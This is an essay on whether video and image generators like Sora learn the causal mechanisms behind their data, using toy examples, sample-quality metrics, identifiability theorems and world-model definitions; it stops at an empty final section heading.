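# Whether a controllable, scalable generative model has learned the mechanisms behind its data, and how to test it

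## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples and then produces new ones of the same kind, such as images, videos, text or protein structures. The best known are the language models behind chatbots and the video generators that turn a sentence into a short film. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) compares popular and textbook definitions and finds several recurring elements, none of which concerns how the data came about: training data, outputs that resemble those data without duplicating them, and usually some way for a user to control the result.

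Most data come from a process. Gravity produces the motion in a video of a falling cup, and the rules of chess limit which moves can follow one another in a game record. A process is a mechanism when someone can state it precisely enough to predict what would happen if one part changed. Some generative models now follow instructions closely (controllability) and improve steadily as their developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power (scalability). Several of their developers take this as a sign that the models have learned the mechanisms behind their data.

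### How the models train and generate

A next-token model treats its data as a sequence of small units called tokens: pieces of words, moves in a game, patches of an image. The chain rule of probability turns the probability of a whole sequence into a product of one-step predictions,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

and a neural network supplies each factor. During training the network receives the true beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimizer then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that really came next. To generate, the program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and predicts again. Tewari points out a mismatch here, known as exposure bias: in training the network continues real sequences, while in generation it continues its own, mistakes included.

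To build a diffusion model, developers add random noise of a chosen strength to a real image or clip and train a network to recover the original. To generate a new one, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, using the network's current estimate of the clean image or clip. The network receives a text description along with the noisy input during both training and generation, which is how a prompt steers the result.

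Sora, the video model that OpenAI announced in February 2024, works this way. According to OpenAI's technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the developers compress each video and then cut it into patches that extend over space and time. Generation starts from a grid of noisy patches for the whole clip, so the network removes noise from the end of a fall together with its beginning. This procedure does not require the network to compute where a ball is from where it was a moment earlier, as a physics engine does when it moves objects in games and engineering tools.

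Neither training procedure contains a term for gravity or for the rules of chess. If a network comes to compute them, it does so because computing them lowers its prediction error.

### OpenAI's claim

The best-known statement of the claim is in OpenAI's Sora report. OpenAI wrote that video models trained at scale acquire several simulation abilities without any built-in assumptions about objects or three-dimensional space, and that these abilities "are purely phenomena of scale". People and scenery move consistently through space as the camera turns. Objects often persist when they are hidden or leave the frame. Some actions leave lasting marks, such as a painter's strokes on a canvas or a man's bites in a burger. When prompted with the word "Minecraft", Sora generates footage of the game while also controlling the player. OpenAI concluded from these abilities that further scaling is a promising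 path towards capable simulators of the physical and digital world.

The report also lists failures. Sora does not accurately model how glass shatters, and eating does not always change the food. The burger example therefore counts as a success or a failure depending on whether the bite mark stays. Objects also appear from nowhere, and long clips lose coherence.

OpenAI gave outsiders little basis for weighing the model's successes against its failures. It called its evaluation qualitative and withheld the details of the model. To illustrate scaling, it showed samples generated from the same prompts and random seeds at increasing amounts of training computation. The picture quality visibly improves, but the report doesn't measure whether the physics becomes more accurate.

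OpenAI's ambitions for Sora went beyond the report's careful wording. On its launch page, OpenAI called Sora a foundation for models that can "understand and simulate the real world". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the "GPT-1 of video"*, the developers Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles expected larger models to simulate complex physical processes and causality, much as larger language models had come to produce coherent prose.

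OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), published with the model's release that September, presents Sora 2 as both more controllable and more physically accurate than earlier models, and as "validation" that more scaling on video brings the field closer to simulating reality. Its main example is a missed basketball shot. Earlier models might teleport the ball into the hoop to satisfy the prompt, whereas in Sora 2 it rebounds off the backboard. OpenAI argued that a useful simulator must be able to model failure as well as success. The product closed on April 26, 2026, but this is little evidence for or against the claim. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a narrower business focus and scarce computing power, and a spokesperson said the research team would continue its work on world simulation for robotics.

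One can reasonably argue from such demonstrations that the model has learned a mechanism. A network of limited size cannot store every video, so to predict well across millions of different scenes it needs a compact description that covers them all. For falling objects, the most compact description is the law of fall. Predicting better would then require learning more of the mechanism, and increasing scale would achieve both.

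The claim depends on whether learning the law is the easiest way for a given network to reduce its error on a given dataset. If most test cases closely resemble training examples, imitating those examples may work almost as well. A larger network can also store more examples, so improvement with size is consistent with both learning the law and imitation.

### Three things the claim could mean

"The model has learned the mechanism" can mean that its samples match the distribution of the training data, which is observational fit. For example, rain and open umbrellas often appear together in street videos, and a model with good observational fit generates them together about as often as they appear together in the training data.

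It can also mean interventional accuracy, which requires that when someone changes one cause and leaves the rest alone, the output changes as the real system would. For example, if someone folds the umbrellas on a particular rainy street, the rain should keep falling, because umbrellas do not cause rain. A model that has learned only that open umbrellas and rain occur together may well dry the street, since folded umbrellas usually appear on dry streets in its data.

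The most demanding meaning is internal implementation, which requires the network to contain variables and computations that correspond to the mechanism, such as a quantity that tracks a ball's speed, and to use them to produce its output. A network that represents the ball's speed but doesn't use it to generate its images would not qualify.

OpenAI's examples relate to different meanings of the claim. Consistent scenery under a moving camera is mostly evidence of observational fit. The rebounding basketball suggests interventional accuracy, but a few chosen clips cannot show how often the model gets the rebound right. OpenAI also wrote that some of Sora 2's errors look like mistakes of an "internal agent" that the model implicitly simulates, which is a suggestion about the model's internals based only on its outputs.

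### Three models of a falling ball

A toy case keeps these meanings apart. Suppose that three models train on clips of balls dropped from heights between 1 and 5 m, filmed at 24 frames a second. One is a copier: it stores the clips and returns the one whose height is nearest to the request. Another fits a curve of fall time against height, here the parabola through the times at 1, 3 and 5 m. The last computes the law of fall without air resistance,

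$$t=\sqrt{2h/g},\qquad g=9.81\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

Between 1 and 5 m, nobody could tell the three models apart by eye. If the stored clips lie 10 cm apart, the copier misses the requested height by at most 5 cm, which shifts the landing by about 0.01 s, less than the 0.042 s that a single frame lasts. The parabola's error is just as small. All three models also follow the requested height, so the ball lands after roughly 0.6 s when the request is 2 m and roughly 0.9 s when it is 4 m.

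For a 20 m drop, the law gives 2.02 s. The copier returns its 5 m clip, in which the ball lands after 1.01 s, half the correct time. The parabola gives −0.57 s, which would put the landing before the drop. A straight line fitted to the same range would also have stayed within one frame of the truth there, but at 20 m it gives 3.13 s. The curves diverge at 20 m because the data kept them close together only inside the fitted range.

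Researchers call the copier's behaviour case-based generalization, and *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* found signs of it in video models trained on simulated motion. The paper also states that a model which has learned the true law should extrapolate correctly to situations it has not seen, which the copier fails to do.

Correct extrapolation to a new height is not a sufficient test, though. Suppose the curve-fitter had tried power curves, $t=a\,h^b$. Fitting the clips would have given $b=0.5$ and $a=0.452$, and the curve would have matched the law exactly at 20 m. But the constant $a$ includes the effect of gravity, with no way to change gravity separately. On the Moon, where $g$ is 1.62 m/s², a 5 m fall takes 2.48 s, but the power curve still gives 1.01 s.

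| Model | Largest error, 1–5 m | 20 m on Earth | 5 m on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest clip | about 0.01 s | 1.01 s | 1.01 s |
| Parabola | about 0.01 s | −0.57 s | 1.01 s |
| Power curve | none | 2.02 s | 1.01 s |
| Law, with g as a variable | none | 2.02 s | 2.48 s |

So "interventional accuracy" always needs a rider: accuracy under which changes? The power curve has it for height and lacks it for gravity.

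A model's outputs can mislead in both directions. A model that computes the law may still fail at 20 m because the part that processes captions was not trained on the number 20 and passes on the wrong height. A model could also pass every test without computing the law, by looking up answers in a table that a physicist had filled in for every height and planet a tester is likely to try. Only an inspection of the model's internals would reveal the table.

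### What sample-quality measures compute

Developers of image and video generators commonly report a Fréchet distance. To obtain one, they run a set of real videos and a set of generated videos through a separate, already trained network that turns each video into a list of numbers describing its content. They then compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those lists for the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$), and compare the two:

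$$d^2=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

The Fréchet distance is zero when the means and covariances agree. The usual version is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for images and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) for videos.

This distance compares two sets of videos without tracking which request produced which video. If the prompts were shuffled so that the person who asked for 2 m got the 4 m clip, the distance would stay the same. Because it cannot measure whether the model followed a request, it also cannot measure whether the model responded correctly to a changed cause. The copier would score very well because its clips are real, and it would beat a model that computes the law of fall perfectly but draws its balls slightly too glossy.

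In a human preference test, raters see two videos made from the same prompt and choose the better one, and the developer reports the share of wins or a ranking built from those choices. Raters would notice if the prompts were shuffled, but they judge only whether each clip looks good and fits its prompt. They do not see the same scene with one cause altered, and they usually have no recording of what would really have happened. A tester could add both by choosing a change, working out the correct result and asking raters to check it, but the score would then measure physical accuracy rather than preference.

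Both methods use only the finished output, so neither gives evidence about the model's internal implementation. They measure only part of observational fit. *World Models*, a survey from June 2026, warns that people may call a generator with a good FVD a "world model" even though it cannot predict the effect of an action. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) separates the evaluation of generated content into basic quality, physical persistence and causality.

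### The dispute over "world model"

Much of the public argument about Sora was about whether it deserves to be called a world model. The idea dates back to at least 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small-scale model of reality and of its own possible actions, which lets a person try out alternatives before acting. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that the term has since become a label for everything current AI systems lack, while nobody has settled what a world model should model.

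Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, gives the term a fairly exact sense. At its centre is a transition model,

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

the probability of the next state given the current state and an action. Alongside it stand a model of what the agent observes in each state and a model of the reward. A text-to-video generator fits this badly. It takes a prompt at the start, delivers a clip, and offers no point in between at which anyone could act.

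*OpenWorldLib* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) builds on that gap by defining a world model as one that forms internal representations from perception, simulates the consequences of actions, and has long-term memory, in order to understand and predict a complex world. The paper places text-to-video generation outside a world model's core tasks and gives the treatment of Sora as a world model as the prominent misunderstanding. The team includes researchers from Kuaishou, which makes the video generator Kling, so this view does not come only from outside the industry.

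Zeng and colleagues grant that generating videos demonstrates some understanding of physics, but they exclude Sora because it lacks perceptual input and interaction. They also exclude talking-avatar videos, partly because these serve entertainment. A definition based on a system's inputs and purpose doesn't settle whether the system has learned physical laws. A generator could fail these criteria and still have learned the law of falling bodies, while an interactive model with the right inputs could generate balls that fall at the wrong speed.

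Robotics researchers define a world model by its use. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) requires the model to predict how a robot and its surroundings change under actions, in a form that helps with control or planning. Generating plausible future video is not enough to qualify, although the survey mainly covers video generators with action inputs added.

Because of that overlap, others count video generators as steps toward world models. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a paper on evaluating robot controllers, calls them naturally well suited as a foundation for world modelling. *MemLearner* (2026) describes video world models as a promising path, citing their photorealism and the volume of available data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described the company's Veo generator similarly, according to The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model*.

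Companies have meanwhile moved from generating clips to generating worlds that a user can act in. Google announced Genie 4 on October 27, 2026, according to takoekino.pro's *Мир за 30 секунд* (2026). For up to two minutes, the user can move through a generated scene with the keyboard and change it with typed instructions. Genie 4 therefore accepts the user actions that Sora lacked, but this does not by itself mean that it has learned physics. The reviewer in TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* objected that a model can show a ball rolling convincingly down a hill without having learned any physics.

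Two well-known critics of Sora object on grounds other than interaction. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that predicting pixels is the wrong task. According to The Decoder's summary, he holds that a model can assign probabilities to the symbols in text because there are finitely many, but that the possible continuations of a video are too numerous and differ too finely for this to work. He is predicting which method will succeed, which leaves open what any particular trained network contains.

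The day after Sora's release, Gary Marcus wrote that it did not understand physics and would not. He pointed to its clips, including one in which a man in a tan shirt walks behind another man and vanishes. This is a fair counterexample to object permanence, but OpenAI had claimed only that Sora showed it "often, though not always". A single lapse cannot show whether a model has failed to learn object permanence or has learned it unreliably.

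Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, come closest to addressing the mechanism instead of the label. They surveyed 200 works, excluding pure text-to-video systems without interactive or conditional control, and concluded that current world models sample from a learned distribution of visual patterns rather than solve for how a physical system evolves. They infer this from the models' errors, including objects that vanish, geometry that drifts and identical actions that produce different results. These errors show that the models are poor simulators, but a survey of papers cannot establish that they contain no physical law at all.

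Wang and colleagues count controllability as a main contribution of 62.5 percent of the works and physics of 17 percent, but they stress that these figures measure research attention, not success. Of the 163 papers that built a system, only 6 let users query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. A tester can read the ball's height and speed from a traditional simulator at any moment, but with almost all of these models has to estimate them from the picture or inspect the network's internals.

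## What can be proved about fitting data and learning its mechanism

OpenAI's case for Sora, like the case that others make for newer generators, comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model is controllable.
2. The model scales.
3. The best explanation of both facts is that the model has learned the mechanism behind its data.
4. Therefore the model has probably learned the mechanism.

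Developers can establish the first two premises by measurement. The third compares explanations, so supporting it requires showing that shortcuts like the copier in the falling-ball example would probably not have produced the control and improvement that developers observe. The copier is controllable, and it also scales. With a clip for every centimetre instead of every 10 cm, its largest timing error between 1 and 5 m shrinks from about 0.01 s to about 0.001 s, but its answer for a 20 m drop stays as wrong as before.

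Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that the model has learned the mechanism, $S$ the hypothesis that it uses a shortcut, and $E$ the evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid S)}.$$

The last fraction is the strength of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that has learned the mechanism would produce convincing clips that follow their prompts with probability 0.95, and a model that has learned a shortcut would do so with probability 0.6. Seeing such clips multiplies the odds that the model has learned the mechanism by about 1.6, which raises a starting probability of 50 percent to 61 percent. If the two models would instead pass a harder test with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a pass would multiply the odds by 9 and raise the same starting probability to 90 percent.

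Five pieces of the weak evidence would multiply the odds by about 10 if they were independent. Demonstration clips are rarely independent, since a shortcut that works on one ordinary prompt will probably work on the next. Failure on the easy test is much more informative than success. With the same numbers, a failure divides the odds by 8, because a model with the mechanism would fail only 5 percent of the time and a model with a shortcut would fail 40 percent of the time.

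The argument from compactness is that a network of limited size has to find a short description of its data. This argument affects the prior odds $P(M)/P(S)$, and someone who finds it persuasive can reasonably start with $P(M)$ above 50 percent. But two equally short descriptions can fit the same data perfectly and still imply different mechanisms.

### A lamp and a floor

Suppose a camera records the brightness of a lamp, $L$, and of the floor below it, $F$, on many occasions. Zero stands for the average brightness, so negative values are possible. In the first model the lamp lights the floor:

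$$L\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\qquad F=0.8L+N,\qquad N\sim\mathcal N(0,0.36),$$

where the noise $N$ is independent of the lamp. The variance of $F$ is $0.8^2+0.36=1$, and the covariance of $L$ and $F$ is 0.8. The reversed model starts from the floor, with $F\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$ and $L=0.8F+N'$, where $N'$ again has variance 0.36. As physics this is absurd, but it gives the same variances and the same covariance. For normal distributions with mean zero these determine everything, so the two models have exactly the same joint distribution.

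Now someone uses a separate spotlight to hold the floor's brightness at 2. If the lamp lights the floor, the spotlight doesn't affect the lamp, and the mean of $L$ stays at 0. In the reversed model, the lamp's brightness depends on the floor's, so the mean of $L$ rises to 1.6.

| | Lamp lights floor | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of L on occasions when F happens to be 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Mean of L after someone sets F to 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
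| Mean of F after someone sets L to 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

A generator could contain either model and fit the observational data perfectly. More recordings of the same kind would not help distinguish the two models, and neither would a larger network. Compactness does not distinguish them either, since both use the same two numbers, 0.8 and 0.36.

The tie depends on the normal distribution. If the relation is linear and the noise is not normal, a fit in the wrong direction leaves errors that still depend on the predictor, and methods for causal discovery use this to find the direction. Video also provides the order of events, which often rules out a reversed model, but not here. Light crosses a room in a few billionths of a second, so a camera at 24 frames a second shows the lamp and floor brightening together. The order of events also doesn't rule out a hidden common cause.

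### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

The question in the first row of the table is observational, meaning that it is about what goes together in the recordings. The questions in the other rows are about interventions, in which someone sets a variable and so cuts it off from its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged such questions in a hierarchy with counterfactuals at the top. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened on one particular occasion if something had been different, given what actually happened.

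*From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual. Suppose that on one evening $L$ was 1 and $F$ was 1.1. We first infer that evening's noise, which in the first model is $1.1-0.8=0.3$. We then set $L$ to the imagined value, say 2, and recompute the floor with the same noise, which gives $1.6+0.3=1.9$. A plain intervention would have given 1.6 on average, because it doesn't use the noise from that evening.

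Knowing the effects of every intervention isn't always enough to determine counterfactuals. For example, we can change the first model so that the noise is subtracted instead of added whenever $L$ is above 1.5. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, this doesn't change the distribution of observations or the distribution of outcomes under any intervention. But the counterfactual for that evening becomes $1.6-0.3=1.3$ instead of 1.9.

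*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) summarises a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, which states that full knowledge of the observational distribution is almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions.

This matters for controllability because a text prompt normally works like an observation. The network is trained on captioned clips, so for a prompt such as "a bright floor" it learns to produce what usually accompanies that caption, including a bright lamp, which is correct for an observation. *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with CausalGAN, an image generator built around a causal graph of facial attributes. When a user asks for faces that have a mustache, it returns only men, as in its training photographs.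 When the user intervenes on the mustache and leaves age and gender alone, it returns women with mustaches too.

Prompting and intervening give the same result when whatever set the variable in the training data was unrelated to everything else. If a coin toss decides whether the lamp is on, for example, the clips labelled "lamp on" show exactly what switching it on does. So a generator can learn the effects of interventions from ordinary prediction if its data contain suitable interventions. In internet footage, people tend to switch on lamps when it gets dark, so the clips mix the effects of the lamp with those of darkness.

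### Why a perfect fit leaves the latent variables open

In the lamp example the camera records both variables of interest, but a video generator receives only pixels and has to form its own latent variables, the internal quantities from which it builds its output. Independent component analysis is the classical theory of this problem. It assumes that statistically independent sources $s$ produce the data through a mixing function, $x=g(s)$, and the goal is to recover the sources from the data alone, up to their order and scale. This works when the mixing is linear and the sources are non-normal. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) credits Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen (1999) with showing that recovery generally fails when $g$ may be nonlinear.

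A construction with two variables shows why. It replaces $x_1$ with its rank, $u_1=P(X_1\le x_1)$, and $x_2$ with its rank among cases with the same $x_1$, $u_2=P(X_2\le x_2\mid X_1=x_1)$. For any continuous data, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent and uniform, and if the density is positive, the data can be recovered from them exactly, so they qualify as sources. But starting with $x_2$ instead gives a different pair that also qualifies, and both pairs may be unrelated to the process that produced the data.

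For the lamp and the floor, the two orders give the noise terms of the two causal models. In standard units, the first order yields $e_1=L$ and $e_2=(F-0.8L)/0.6$, the lamp's level and the floor's departure from what the lamp predicts. The second yields $e_1'=F$ and $e_2'=(L-0.8F)/0.6$. A little algebra connects them:

$$e_1'=0.8\,e_1+0.6\,e_2,\qquad e_2'=0.6\,e_1-0.8\,e_2.$$

This is a reflection of the plane, and a cloud of independent standard normal points looks the same after any rotation or reflection.

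The theorem of Locatello and colleagues generalises this step. They call a representation disentangled when a change in one true factor changes one learned factor. If $z$ has a density and at least two independent components, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, although every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$. The proof is to convert each component to a standard normal variable using its ranks, multiply the result by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries (a rotation or reflection that mixes all the components), and convert back. A generator that builds images from $z$ and another that builds them from $f(z)$ can then produce identical data. A representation that is disentangled for one generator is entangled for the other, and no method that uses only the images can determine which generator is right.

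Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple images. The models were all variational autoencoders, in which one network compresses an image into a few latent variables and another rebuilds it. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

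The theorem does not rule out that a given network finds the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem ignores structure that real data may have, and that training may naturally favour the right solution. The theorem also assumes unlabelled data, whereas large generators train with captions and, for video, with the order of frames. It applies almost literally to the starting noise of a diffusion model, which is standard normal. Rotating that noise does not change the distribution of the outputs, so its separate components have no privileged meaning. For large generators, the theorem still implies that fit alone, however good, cannot prove that the latent variables are the right ones.

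### Whether a latent variable can be a cause

Some object that it makes no sense to call latent variables "right", because they never cause the data. They argue that a cause comes before its effect, while a latent variable is a summary that someone attributes to the data at the same moment, much as a centre of mass summarises where a body's particles are without pushing any of them. A variational autoencoder can fit its data arbitrarily well even when its latent variables mean nothing.

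The statistician Radford Neal accepted the mathematical part of this. The formula for such a model,

$$p(x)=\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz,$$

contains nothing about whether $z$ causes $x$. But he thought it sometimes useful to see $z$ that way. Let $z$ be the position, orientation and velocity of an object, and $x$ the pixels of a camera pointed at it. As long as no forces act, the present $z$ predicts the future $z$. The present pixels do not predict the future pixels, since a single image does not show how fast the object is moving. The objector answered that the physical object causes the pixels, while $z$ is at most an abstraction from it. Position, orientation and velocity do not even determine the colours.

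Neal has the stronger argument here. A latent variable can stand for a cause, and then it supports predictions that the pixels alone do not. But he chose $z$ to be physical quantities, and training does not guarantee that a network's variables will be. Whether they stand for causes depends on whether changing one alters the output as changing the real thing would. The objector's remark about colours is also useful. Anyone who claims that a model has learned "the mechanism" has to say which variables they mean. For example, the full causal history of a handwritten digit includes a hand, a pen, ink and a scanner, and nobody expects a generator of digits to model all of it.

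### What extra information can settle

The two lamp models are no longer symmetric once something varies in a known way. Suppose the camera also records a second series of evenings, on which the lamp's brightness has variance 4 instead of 1. If the lamp lights the floor, the coefficient stays at 0.8 and the noise variance at 0.36, and only the lamp's variance changes. To fit the new recordings, the reversed model has to change its coefficient from 0.8 to about 1.10, its noise variance from 0.36 to about 0.49, and the floor's variance as well. Anyone who assumes that few mechanisms change at a time will prefer the first model. The new evenings also expose the reflected latent variables, because $e_1'$ and $e_2'$ then have a correlation of about 0.58.

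The label that separates the two series is an auxiliary variable. Later theorems on nonlinear independent component analysis, by Hyvärinen, Ilyes Khemakhem and others, show that such a variable can restore identifiability. They typically require the sources to be independent once the label is known, and their distributions to change with the label in enough different ways.

Interventions distinguish the two models more directly. If someone sets the floor to 2 ten times, the lamp readings will average about 0 ± 0.3 under the first model and about 1.6 ± 0.2 under the second. When the variables are observed only through pixels, the experimenter also needs to know or assume which interventions affect which variables.

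Large generators have many captions that could serve as auxiliary variables, but a caption usually describes the finished scene. Among scenes captioned "bright floor", a dim lamp tends to go with some other source of light, so causes that were independent become correlated once the caption is known, which violates the independence requirement.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) start from this kind of correlation. They model a high-level concept as an effect of its parts. For example, "bicycle" applies only when wheels, frame and handlebars are arranged correctly, so knowing that an image shows a bicycle makes the parts depend on one another. They prove that data of this kind can determine the concepts component by component, meaning that each learned quantity is an invertible function of exactly one true quantity.

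The theorem places four conditions on the true process. The image must contain all the information about the concepts, and the probability densities must be smooth. A concept with $k$ parts must take at least $k+1$ values that affect the distribution of those parts in sufficiently different ways. Finally, the connections must be sparse enough that, for each part, some set of higher-level concepts has only that part in common. For example, if bicycles and wheelbarrows share only wheels, comparing them isolates the wheel. If knights and horses always appear together, however, a model can learn only a single concept that combines them.

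The learned model must match the data distribution exactly and meet the first two conditions, and no learned concept may have more parts than its true counterpart. The proof works from the top level down. Captions serve as auxiliary variables that identify the group of top-level concepts each caption word influences. Intersecting these groups isolates individual concepts, which then serve as auxiliary variables for the level below.

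This result is closer to real generators than most identifiability theory, but ordinary training does not enforce the limit on the number of parts. Kong and colleagues impose sparsity afterwards by training sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features, on the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell at three noise levels. They call this an approximation to the theorem's condition, but nobody can check it because nobody knows how many parts the true concepts have. When they varied the sparsity, too little gave a tangled graph and too much gave one that no longer explained the image. This is a sensible way to choose a setting, but it does not prove that the setting is correct. The abstract of the first version, from December 2025, extended the result to language models, but the main text of the revised paper treats only text-to-image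 models. The concepts are things like a cat's face and its eyes, so even a perfect version of the result would identify what is in a picture and how it is composed, but not any law of how things move.

### Independent mechanisms and extrapolation

In *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020) require only that a generator respond correctly to one chosen family of changes, which is a weaker requirement than identifiability. They describe the true process as two steps, $x=f_2(f_1(z))$, and assume that a network with the same two steps fits the data perfectly. The network may still split the computation between the steps differently, because it can apply an invertible operation at the end of the first step and undo it at the start of the second without changing the output.

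Their example is a generator of eyes. The first step places two points a certain distance apart, and the second draws an eye at each. Stretching the result of the first step should move the eyes apart without changing their shape. If the first step also encodes part of the eyes' shape, the same stretch distorts the eyes.

Standard training can favour the wrong division between steps. In a simplified model, each of two steps multiplies every number in a list by its own factor, and only the products of the two steps' factors affect the fit. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights on small random samples of data, tends to make the two factors in each product equal. If the true first step multiplies by (4, 1) and the second by (1, 1), training drifts towards (2, 1) for both, which gives the same products. Swapping the two entries of the first step, which is what a stretch amounts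 to in the smallest version of the model, then gives (1, 4) in the true process but (2, 2) in the trained one.

Besserve and colleagues looked for the same effect in a variational autoencoder trained on photographs of celebrities. They stretched the activity of one hidden layer horizontally by a factor of 1.5. After 10,000 training steps, stretching an intermediate layer moved the eyes apart while mostly preserving their size, as it should. Stretching a finer layer caused slight artefacts, which were worse after 40,000 more steps. An extra training step that pushed the layers towards independence limited these artefacts.

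This result is awkward for premise 3 because more training made a model respond worse to a change. But it is only one case, with one kind of change and a network that is small by current standards. The researchers also suggest that the intermediate layer did better because it had more channels trained in parallel. If they are right, size might protect a large generator from the drift. We can't tell from the theory whether it would, because the theory assumes that the network's layers correspond to the steps of the true process. There is no reason to expect this of a video generator trained on whatever its developers could collect.

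### What capable agents must encode

Another group of theorems starts from performance and works back to the model. An early predecessor is the "good regulator theorem" of 1970. As Richens and Everitt point out, it establishes only that some optimal controller responds in a fixed way to the state of the system it controls, and that response could be trivial. People often cite the theorem as proof of a stronger claim, that any good controller of a system must contain a model of it.

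Their own theorem concerns an agent that sees part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a score. Suppose the agent sees the floor's brightness and guesses the lamp's, with the squared error as its penalty. When the floor's brightness is 2, the best guess is 1.6. If the agent learns that someone set the floor to 2 with a spotlight, the best guess becomes 0 if the lamp lights the floor, but stays at 1.6 in the reversed model. If the agent still guesses 1.6 in the real room, its average penalty is 3.56 instead of 1. So when an agent guesses well both with and without the spotlight, we can tell from its guesses alone which variable causes the other.

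Richens and Everitt prove this in general. A local change to an environment alters one variable without reference to the others. If an agent makes the best decision under every local change and every random mixture of such changes, then for almost all environments, one can reconstruct from its decisions the full causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the score.

The proof works out probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent wins a prize for guessing whether a floor is bright or dark. A tester announces that she will switch on the lamp with probability $p$ and otherwise black out the floor. If a lit lamp makes the floor bright with probability $q$, the floor is bright with probability $pq$, and a good agent bets on "bright" once $pq$ exceeds one half. If such an agent switches its bet at $p=0.625$, the tester can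 infer that $q=0.8$. Other mixtures of interventions give the other probabilities.

The reconstruction is still approximately correct if the agent's score falls slightly short of the best possible. The error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, though the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions under such changes.

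The assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, and its decision must not affect the environment, which is true of prediction but not of most robots. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, proves the result "even under mediation", meaning for agents whose decisions do affect the environment.

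A generator that predicts what follows a change can count as an agent here, with prediction as its decision. The theorem would then apply if the generator predicted well under changes to every variable. But this interventional accuracy is what the developers' argument was supposed to establish, and following prompts and improving with scale do not guarantee it. Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many environments gives a network an incentive to learn a causal model. They add that the incentive is useless when the training data do not determine the causal model, as with passive recordings of the lamp and the floor.

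Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, all visible to it, and fixed probabilities $P$ of moving from one state to another after an action. It receives goals that consist of up to $n$ steps in sequence. On every goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. From its choices one can then recover each probability with an error of at most

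$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method again uses either-or choices. One offers the agent a goal it can reach in two ways, for example by having an action succeed at most 30 times in 50 attempts or by having it succeed more than 30 times. Its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and varying the threshold lets one estimate the action's probability of success.

For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.11 with goals of 50 steps and about 0.01 with goals of 5,000. The guarantee is weak for rare events. With $P=0.001$ and 50 steps, the permitted error is almost seven times the probability itself, so an agent can do well without having learned how often unlikely things happen. There is provably no guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

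They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell as the goals got longer, roughly as the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, but the environment was much simpler than a street scene.

The recovered model is predictive and need not be fully causal. An agent that controls a switch can reach any goal about the lamp and the floor if it knows the probability of each combination of lamp and floor states after each press. It doesn't need to know whether the lamp lights the floor or the floor lights the lamp. An agent therefore needs more causal knowledge to cope with changed environments than with new goals.

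Neither theorem shows how an agent works internally. Richens and colleagues state that theirs proves a world model exists in the agent's policy, the rule that maps situations and goals to actions, but leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan. A large enough table of correct actions would satisfy the theorem. The 2025 result adds little for generators that take a user's actions as input, because they are already built to predict a distribution over the next frames for each action. Only measurement can show whether those predictions are accurate.

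## Steering experiments: what control over outputs shows

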